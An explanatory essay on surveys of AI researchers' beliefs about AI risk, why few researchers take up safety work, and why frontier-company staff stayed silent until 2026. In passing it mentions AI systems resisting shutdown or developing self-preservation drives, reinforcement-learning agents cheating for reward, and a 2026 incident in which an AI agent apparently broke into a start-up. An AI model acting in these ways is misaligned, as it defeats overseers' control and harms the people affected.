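O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), at University College London (UCL), thought that surveys asking for predictions hide how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they invited 99,516 people who had written papers on AI since 2020, including scientists in other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and participants were not paid. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people they invited.

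The respondents were mostly positive about AI. Some 87% thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, while 9% thought the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Not all of the 87% were enthusiastic, since the figure includes people who think the risks are as large as the benefits. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for those systems' real-world impacts.

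The most widely repeated result comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories. The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks, and as a sign that researchers largely share Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology.

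The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, 2.0% about advanced AI, 1.6% about safety in general and 1.0% about disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is still a small minority, though about three and a half times the original figure. Either way, a larger group, nearly a quarter of respondents, mentioned problems people cause with AI through malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

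### How both results can be true

The two surveys measure different things, the probability of a named outcome and a person's greatest worry, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. In one, half of researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction or something about as bad. In the other, only about 3% worry about existential risk most.

Elena, an invented researcher, writes software for reading X-rays. In October 2023 Grace's team asks her for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. She has never thought much about it, can't rule it out, and writes 5%. The next summer O'Donovan's team asks what worries her most. She has just watched a fake video of a politician spread among her relatives, so she writes "misinformation". Both answers are honest. If every researcher were like Elena, Grace would report a median of 5%, and O'Donovan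 would report that existential risk was nobody's biggest worry.

Conversely, a colleague of Elena's might put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and still name it as the greatest worry, because nothing else would be as bad. The 3% therefore doesn't show that the other 97% think extinction is unlikely.

When Grace and colleagues asked about concern instead of probability, they got answers much like O'Donovan's. Of eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%. Dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, each got 73%. Respondents were less concerned about a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its developers had set its goals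 wrongly.

Elena's answers are still odd. If she meant her 5% literally and had extinction in mind, she would expect AI to kill 400 million people on average, and it would be strange to worry more about fake videos. She might think the catastrophe is a long way off, or have in mind a loss of control that leaves most people alive. Or her 5% might be a way of saying that she doesn't know. We can't tell which from either survey, and it matters a great deal for policy. A government would have good reason to accept a long delay if researchers believed in a 5% chance of extinction, but less reason if they only meant that they couldn't rule it out.

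### Smaller surveys

The smaller surveys, three of which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, mostly support the view that researchers see both large benefits and large risks. Bao and colleagues published a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in 2025, with a response rate of about 8%. When they grouped respondents by how they perceived AI's risks and benefits, the largest group, 40.9%, saw both as high, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive and 9.5% were sceptical.

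The Pew Research Center (2025) compared the public with 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the scientific society behind the sceptical panel of 2009, got 475 responses from its members. Given a choice, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This is fairly weak evidence of how much progress they would give up, because hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance, and a developer could pursue both aims. More informatively, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People who think so will naturally find warnings about superintelligence less urgent, so part of the disagreement about safety is a disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

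In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, another team surveyed researchers who work on language. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Only 327 people took part, about 5% of those the team hoped to reach. "Plausible" is also vague, and respondents might disagree about whether a 2% chance qualifies.

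In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their estimates for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, so even the least worried of them matched the median in Grace's survey. The table compares them with other groups:

| When | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
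| 2019 | 524 machine learning researchers | Extremely bad in the long run | 2% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in a tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| October 2023 | 2,704 authors of AI papers | Extremely bad in the long run | 5% |
| February 2026 | 59 safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

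The rows cover different outcomes, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between the last two groups is too large for wording to explain. People who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it. The 25% is therefore good evidence of what leaders in the safety field believe, but not of what practitioners in general believe.

The safety leaders also didn't prioritize technical research. When they picked up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical AI safety research, while advocacy and policy came near the top. An institution that hired more alignment researchers would be doing what most published AI researchers seem to want, but these safety leaders think other work is more urgent.

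### The dispute over Grace's survey

Some of the people Grace's team invited objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading them, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He also disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

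Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to only some of the questions. The three versions in the first table didn't ask respondents to assume that such machines will exist, and two of them produced the same 5% median as the question that did. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. Without a mechanism, respondents may have imagined different events, and nobody can check their reasoning.

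A more technical worry is that people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of other rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, points out that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that researchers who have thought more about AI risk, and so have probably compared it with other rare dangers, don't give lower figures. These replies are reasonable, but it would be better to show AI researchers the same odds before asking for their estimates.

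The critics also point to the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's influence over the field's agenda. Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any particular donor. She adds that much of the money went to paying respondents, to reduce bias in the sample.

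The funders' interests are a good reason to look closely at the questions, which anyone can do because the team published them with the anonymised answers. O'Donovan and colleagues also have a point of view. They criticise Grace's survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and they argue that policymakers should concentrate on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their question about worries was open-ended, so it did not prompt respondents to mention extinction, but it also did not measure how likely they think extinction is.

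### Who chose to answer

Self-selection is the most serious problem, because in both surveys most of the people invited didn't answer. Margaret Mitchell, who signed DAIR's reply to the pause letter, ignored Grace's invitation and suspects that other busy people did too, which would leave a more junior sample. Grace's team did find that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to respond, but seniority made little difference to the estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also objected that the six venues didn't include the main AI ethics conferences. That probably left out many of the people most likely to put present harms first.

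The more common suspicion is that people who fear extinction were keener to take part. Grace concedes that safety researchers probably did respond more often. But the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and just 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Grace's best evidence against the suspicion is that those who had thought about these impacts only a little, or very little, still gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. People who have barely considered the danger are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about it.

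Some sceptics may have opened the survey, disliked it as Dietterich did, and left. Grace and colleagues counted 492 people who opened it and answered nothing. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would lower the share of researchers who put it at 5% or more from 58% to 49%. The median would fall just below 5%, and the overall picture would hardly change. However, about 15,000 others never opened the survey, and their views are unknown.

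O'Donovan's survey is more exposed to this problem. Grace points out that its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for her own, and that the team seems to have excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. They didn't pay respondents, so they had to rely mostly on interest to attract them.

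News reports in January 2024 spoke of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American. But the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, and Grace thinks respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. The survey is much better evidence that researchers think AI could go terribly wrong than that they expect it to kill everyone.

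### Companies and universities

The surveys show only small differences between company researchers and academics in their views on AI risk, whereas company researchers should be much less worried if money decided those views. In Grace's survey, both groups gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or disempowerment. Company researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes, giving a median of 30% to a future that is good on balance, compared with 25% among academics.

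O'Donovan and colleagues found that industry researchers were more likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether AI companies should need permission from creators before training on their work. About 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics wanted explicit permission.

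This is decent evidence that working in industry doesn't by itself stop people from seeing a danger. It is much weaker evidence about the frontier companies, because "industry" includes a bank's data scientists as well as the people who train OpenAI's models, and neither team reports the frontier companies separately. Both teams also found their respondents through published papers, so they missed engineers who build AI systems without publishing. Company researchers who did publish were less likely than academics to answer Grace's survey, and 77% of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

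Surveys provide the least information about the staff who could most directly slow a frontier company down. The letter that more than 1,000 of them signed in 2026 shows that many want some form of pacing. It doesn't show what share do, because it gave those who disagreed no way to register their view.

### Opinion since 2024

Some forecasts in Grace's survey are already badly out of date. In October 2023, the respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's agents solved one in less than three years. The respondents were judging the risks of a technology they expected to develop much more slowly than it has.

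The earlier surveys give some reason to doubt that researchers are more worried now, because between 2022 and 2023 they came to expect faster progress without becoming more afraid of it. Their forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Their answers to the direct questions about extinction barely changed, even though ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both of the famous open letters came out during that period.

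Preferences about speed are even harder to apply to the present. Someone who chose "current speed" in 2023 was endorsing the pace of 2023. If AI progress has since sped up as much as Amodei thinks, the same person might now want it to slow down, even if their preferred pace hasn't changed.

Two studies from 2026 give a more recent view, though neither is a survey of AI authors or company staff. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the technology of the century, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Most individual forecasts moved very little. About 57.5% of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20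 years, against 42% of the public.

In the other study, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a catastrophe meant losses of more than $100 billion, a million deaths, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. A single very destructive cyberattack could meet that definition while leaving humanity in control, so we can't compare this 10% with Grace's 5%.

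The first panel finished answering in May and MIT published its study in June, so neither could reflect reactions to the Hugging Face incident in July. Grace ran another survey of AI authors in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 survey of authors or frontier company staff.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Researchers would now recognise the subject of a new survey from even a vague invitation, and some might answer in order to support or oppose a particular campaign, a problem that earlier surveys mostly avoided. Repeating Grace's questions word for word would still be the best way to find out how far opinion has moved. To learn how practitioners would trade safety against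 speed, a survey would also have to ask how many months of progress they would give up for a given reduction in risk, which none of these surveys asked.

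## Why many researchers do not engage with safety questions

Most of the researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But Silva and Oduro found that only about one in eight papers at ten leading conferences in 2025 was mainly about safety or ethics. These findings are compatible, since researchers can want more safety research without doing it themselves. Most AI researchers do not engage with safety questions, usually because they work on something else and think safety is other people's job. They are a different group from the worried employees who keep quiet because they fear retaliation or have signed restrictive contracts.

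### What researchers told Gates

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to Gates's *Interviews*, a site that collects the results, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and the other five were recommended. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

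Of the researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. They were split on both arguments, and those who disagreed often gave the same reasons as declared sceptics, such as that engineers will find the problems in testing. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates adds that most of the conference authors hadn't thought much about the world 50 or more years ahead.

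Gates asked 55 researchers whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, 13 were interested, 35 said no, and four gave answers that fitted none of these categories. Those who said no mainly gave personal reasons rather than discussing the arguments. Some felt it wasn't their problem, because their interests, skills or position lay elsewhere. Others thought they were too far from the forefront of the research to be useful, or wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first. Many researchers also assumed that governments or the leading companies were dealing with it, or would in time. Nearly all of the 13 who were interested said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive.

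Accepting the arguments made little difference. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 68% of those who found the alignment argument valid said no to working on it, compared with 69% of those who didn't. The match is partly luck, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, and only 13 of the 50 had. But it fits Gates's interpretation in *predicting research interest in ai alignment* that people took the question as a more practical one about whether they had the freedom to take on a project close to their current research.

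Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. None of the 12 had expressed an interest in alignment research during the interview, so stated interest seems to be a poor guide to what people will do.

These are high figures for a single conversation, but Gates had no comparison group, and people may have wanted to please an interviewer they liked. Gates thinks the interviewer's attitude matters a lot, and that being friendly and knowing the field helped. The interviews also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when researchers could more easily dismiss advanced AI as a distant prospect.

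### Do they know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about 16% worked in industry and 9% did safety research.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and some answers tended to go together. People who thought future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives" were also likely to think that we can always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

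These clusters of beliefs don't divide the respondents neatly into two camps. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics rated the statement about tools 3.09 on average and the one about self-preservation 3.35, both close to the middle. About 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Hostility to safety work is therefore a poor explanation of why so few of them do any.

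Field also asked how well people knew certain terms:

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation | 63% |
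| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting which category something belongs to | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which of many variables depend directly on each other | 41% |

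Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. The table gives some reason to doubt this. More than 40% of respondents were also unfamiliar with two specialised ideas from machine learning itself, so it is normal in this field not to know a neighbouring specialty. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% thought that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs, which is most of what the term means.

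Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Part of the correlation is probably due to the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and are worried.

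Reading about the danger may worry people, or people who aren't worried may see no reason to read about it. Something else, such as a researcher's specialty, may also influence both reading and worry. Field's survey included a small experiment relevant to the first possibility. Each respondent read one randomly chosen text: an excerpt from Stuart Russell on alignment, an old essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of technology, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weaker intervention than an hour of talking to Gates.

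There is some evidence that beliefs about AGI and research specialty also affect engagement. Gates found that believing AGI will happen at all was close to a precondition for concern about it, and 42% of Field's respondents thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. People who think so have little reason to learn about ideas such as instrumental convergence. In Gates's interviews, reinforcement learning researchers were more sympathetic to the arguments than most, while computer vision researchers were less interested in alignment. Gates warns that the data on specialties were too chaotic to trust, but the pattern is plausible because reinforcement learning researchers are more likely to have seen an agent cheat to get a reward.

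Lack of exposure is therefore part of the explanation, but probably a small part. Even if it explained all of the low concern, it wouldn't explain why researchers who had just heard and accepted the arguments still declined to work on the problem.

### Somebody else's job

Engineers build most AI systems from parts made by other people. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open source projects to find out how this affects their sense of responsibility. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought that dealing with it was the job of someone else in the supply chain.

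Widder and Nafus trace this lack of engagement to modularity, the standard way of organising software. Programmers divide a large system into modules and hide the inner workings of each one, so people can use a module without understanding it. This lets many people work on the system at once, but it also gives each of them a good professional reason to think only about their own part.

At the top of the chain, an academic who invented a general method for optimising models could think of "nothing that would concern me" about its uses, apart from the ways anyone can abuse machine learning. One engineer compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer used it to make gun barrels. In the middle, an engineer who built translation demos from open source parts thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Further down, a technical lead at a company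 that sold virtual reality software to the defence industry was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Even the last people in the development chain can pass responsibility on. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an interview study, found that developers left the main responsibility to their users, even when they were committed to preventing harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment.

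The academic can't control what others do with a published method, and the client does know more about how the service will be used. But if everyone leaves responsibility to others for such reasons, nobody looks for harm that comes from the combination of parts. This can happen even though O'Donovan found that two thirds of researchers think the creators of AI should answer for its impacts, because a researcher can accept that principle and think it applies to someone else.

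Working arrangements also discourage researchers from engaging with safety questions. One engineer said that nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI, so it was "not part of the work". Ethics tasks that could not be turned into a neat technical module were often left undone or given to contractors and lower-status staff.

The same people noticed harm easily once they stepped outside their role. One worked on a general-purpose framework, and when friends asked whether he was getting people killed with drones, he couldn't deny it. Another engineer watched videos of garment workers for a project that would track their movements, and saw that they worked from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. These people could see the harm but didn't think objecting to it was part of their job, so it's hard to call them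 ignorant or indifferent.

Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts, and all but one of the 27 participants identified as men. They asked about the harms of ordinary products, not about extinction. Their explanation applies least well to the frontier companies, which train, test and sell their own models, so they have fewer outsiders to pass responsibility to. It may still apply within these companies. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability becomes diluted inside a single organisation when several teams or levels of management share it, until nobody has to answer for a bad outcome.

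### What researchers wrote when they had to

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. Researchers who would not normally have discussed the subject had to write about it.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. About 10% of papers opted out, which the conference allowed for very theoretical or general work. The share was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, but only 2% in applications. Authors used words for "positive" more often than words for "negative", an average of 4.6 times against 3.6, and a fifth of the statements contained no word for "negative". Ashurst and colleagues admit that counting words is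 a crude method, but a close reading of the statements gave a similar picture.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) covers 300 of these statements. Efficiency, which is mainly a technical virtue, was the most common subject, at 30%. Bias came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, and work or jobs in 6%. Loss of control over AI is not among the eleven kinds of impact the paper lists.

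In 27 of the 300 statements, the authors reasoned that because their work was theoretical, it had no foreseeable consequences, or at least no negative ones. In another 30, the authors also described their work as theoretical but named possible consequences. Distance from applications evidently makes it easier to conclude that work has no consequences, but some theorists still identify them.

Other authors argued that their work added no new danger because it only improved an existing method. This may be true of almost any single paper, but a long series of such papers can turn a weak technology into a powerful one.

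In a small survey of researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year, the great majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. They had little reason to spend longer, because the organisers gave little guidance and said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and an author who described a serious danger had nothing to gain by it. Still, 75% of the theory papers included a statement, even though the rules let many of them opt out. A requirement can evidently get researchers to think about the subject briefly, but they need some kind of reward to write more than a paragraph about it.

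The following year NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which asked authors, among other things, whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. This discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, but authors could use it for more results instead.

The field usually rewards results. One university researcher told Widder and Nafus in an interview that nobody at conferences asks about ethical steps, and that "they just want to see your result". *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Birhane and colleagues as evidence that machine learning research favours technical and quantitative optimisation over societal impacts.

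Bo and colleagues found similar preferences among researchers who do engage with safety questions. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value studies of human subjects less than the others did, and to collaborate less across disciplines. All of them had chosen to work on AI's dangers, so concern alone doesn't seem to change which methods a researcher respects.

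### Separating the explanations

Some researchers don't engage with safety questions because they disagree with the arguments. In Gates's interviews, 22% of researchers thought humanity would never develop AGI, so they had little reason to spend their careers making it safe. But disagreement doesn't seem to be the main cause, because in the small group Gates asked, people who accepted the arguments were not much more willing to work on the problem.

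A researcher's role and skills explain that result better. On this account, researchers engage with a safety problem when it resembles the work they already do, whatever they think of the danger. The growth of safety research at the leading conferences since 2020 fits this explanation quite well. Most of the papers study how current models behave and fail, and Grace's respondents hardly became more afraid between 2022 and 2023. Researchers seem to have moved into safety because it offered work they could do. However, many of the papers may be by new students rather than established researchers who changed direction, and conference counts don't separate the two groups.

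Researchers' incentives are hard to separate from their roles, because money and jobs arrived along with the new research problems. Status is also an incentive. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many frontier researchers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become an insult in Silicon Valley, which puts impressionable young people off working on safety. Technical safety research suffers less from this, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers. Sun also found that many researchers expected mass job losses and some thought AI might kill everyone, but they kept building it. This is one journalist's impression, but it is another sign that researchers' worries are only loosely connected to what they do.

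Some researchers also do not engage because they dislike speculation. One of Field's respondents complained that the assigned reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Respondents rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four. Researchers who dislike speculation would probably become more interested if they saw real cases.

The events of 2026 help test these explanations. Some of Gates's interviewees wanted to see examples in current systems, and the Hugging Face incident is one. If the lack of examples was what held them back, some of them should now be starting safety projects. The same is true if researchers held back because they hadn't been exposed to the concerns, since few can still be unaware that their colleagues discuss extinction. If researchers read the news, agree that it is worrying and return to their usual projects, role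 and incentives will look like the stronger explanations.

An experiment could separate the causes more clearly. It would offer randomly chosen researchers a good summary of the arguments, a worked-out safety project close to their own specialty, or a grant, and then count their safety papers over the next two years. If the obstacle were lack of exposure, the summary would be enough. If it were poor fit with their specialty, the project would do more, and if it were incentives, the grant would do more. Gates's evidence suggests that the project and the grant are more likely to work than the summary, since the researchers who were interested in alignment but not yet working on it mainly asked for more knowledge of the problem, a specific question to work on, or some reward for working on it.

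## Why worried staff kept quiet, and why many spoke out in 2026

Many employees of frontier companies were worried about the dangers of AI, but for years said little in public. If they spoke out, they could lose their reputations, their jobs and sometimes shares they had already earned, and the law gave them little protection. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed an open letter, and six weeks later several wrote under their own names that AI might kill everyone. Most had probably been worried for some time. The Hugging Face incident and their employers' support for the letter made it easier to say so.

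### What speaking out could cost

The mildest risk of speaking out is damage to a researcher's reputation. Connor Leahy is the US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation. He said people had kept quiet because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist", according to The Irish Times. That fear is reasonable in a place where "doomer" is an insult.

David Gray Widder, who had studied with Dawn Nafus how engineers leave responsibility to others, also studied engineers who wanted to act on their ethical concerns. For *It's About Power*, published in 2023, he and three colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve these concerns, because their position was insecure or their employer's incentives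 conflicted with doing so. The paper concludes that engineers need collective power as well as help in recognising ethical problems. Most of the engineers studied did not work at frontier companies, whose researchers are better paid and can easily find another job. But these researchers may have much of their wealth in shares of the company they would be criticising.

OpenAI used those shares to keep people quiet. In May 2024 news broke that it was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Nondisclosure terms protect a company's secrets, but Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that OpenAI's non-disparagement terms would also have barred former employees indefinitely from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2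 million at risk. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

Employees also fear losing their jobs. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor most of her former colleagues can tell who is right, so the case may discourage those colleagues from objecting even if OpenAI's account is true.

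### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, a few weeks after the news about OpenAI's exit terms, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories argued that AI companies had only weak obligations to tell governments what they knew about the risks, and no obligation to tell the public. They said staff were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to act.

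Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the signatories asked companies to lift these agreements, let staff raise concerns anonymously, and encourage public debate. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a reply from a research centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for writing about a piece of paper instead of warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control. But the letter did mention those risks, and people who have signed a confidentiality agreement can hardly give the details.

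### Reporting channels and the law

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit, looked at six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. All six whistleblowers reported their concerns inside the company before going outside, and each case led to some change at the company. These cases are weak evidence of how well reporting usually works, because the public would never have heard about cases in which a company ignored a report and the employee gave up, or cases that a company resolved quietly.

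How well an internal reporting channel works depends on who runs it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channel went through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. The Information reported that OpenAI has since updated its policy, after Anthropic took similar steps. It also reported that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

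American law protects some whistleblowers, but mostly those who report illegal conduct. This was the other complaint in the Right to Warn letter, since many of the risks its signatories feared didn't involve breaking the law. Sayidali and her co-authors, one of whom founded AIWI, give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected that employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government staff, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. California's SB 53 does cover AI safety, but Sayidali and colleagues say it protects a safety disclosure only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who expected an AI agent to break into a start-up would have had trouble arguing that the danger was that large.

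The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes over these reports into private arbitration. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

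Even this bill would do little for someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, because that worry isn't about a specific danger. It would help an employee who had found a flaw in a test environment much more than one who thought there was a 10% chance of extinction.

### Misjudging one's colleagues

People may also keep quiet because they wrongly think they are in the minority. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person takes the others' silence for disagreement and stays quiet too, which misleads the others in the same way.

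Suppose that 60 of the 100 researchers at a company think it should slow down. Ten of them say so whatever the consequences. The other 50 would speak up if they thought most of their colleagues agreed. But they hear only ten people say it, so they guess that about 10% agree, and they keep quiet. Then somebody publishes an anonymous poll showing that 60% want to slow down. Within days, all 60 are calling for a slowdown, although nobody has changed their mind.

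Before the poll, this company would look the same as one where only the ten outspoken researchers were worried. So it's hard to judge what staff think from their silence, or whether they have changed their minds from the fact that many suddenly speak out.

AI researchers misjudge one another's views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, asked language researchers for their own opinions and for their guesses at how others would answer. Fewer than one in five agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field, but respondents expected nearly half to agree. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues valued the study of linguistic structure and work with other disciplines. These mistakes were about research methods, so they don't show that researchers underestimate how worried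 their colleagues are about catastrophe.

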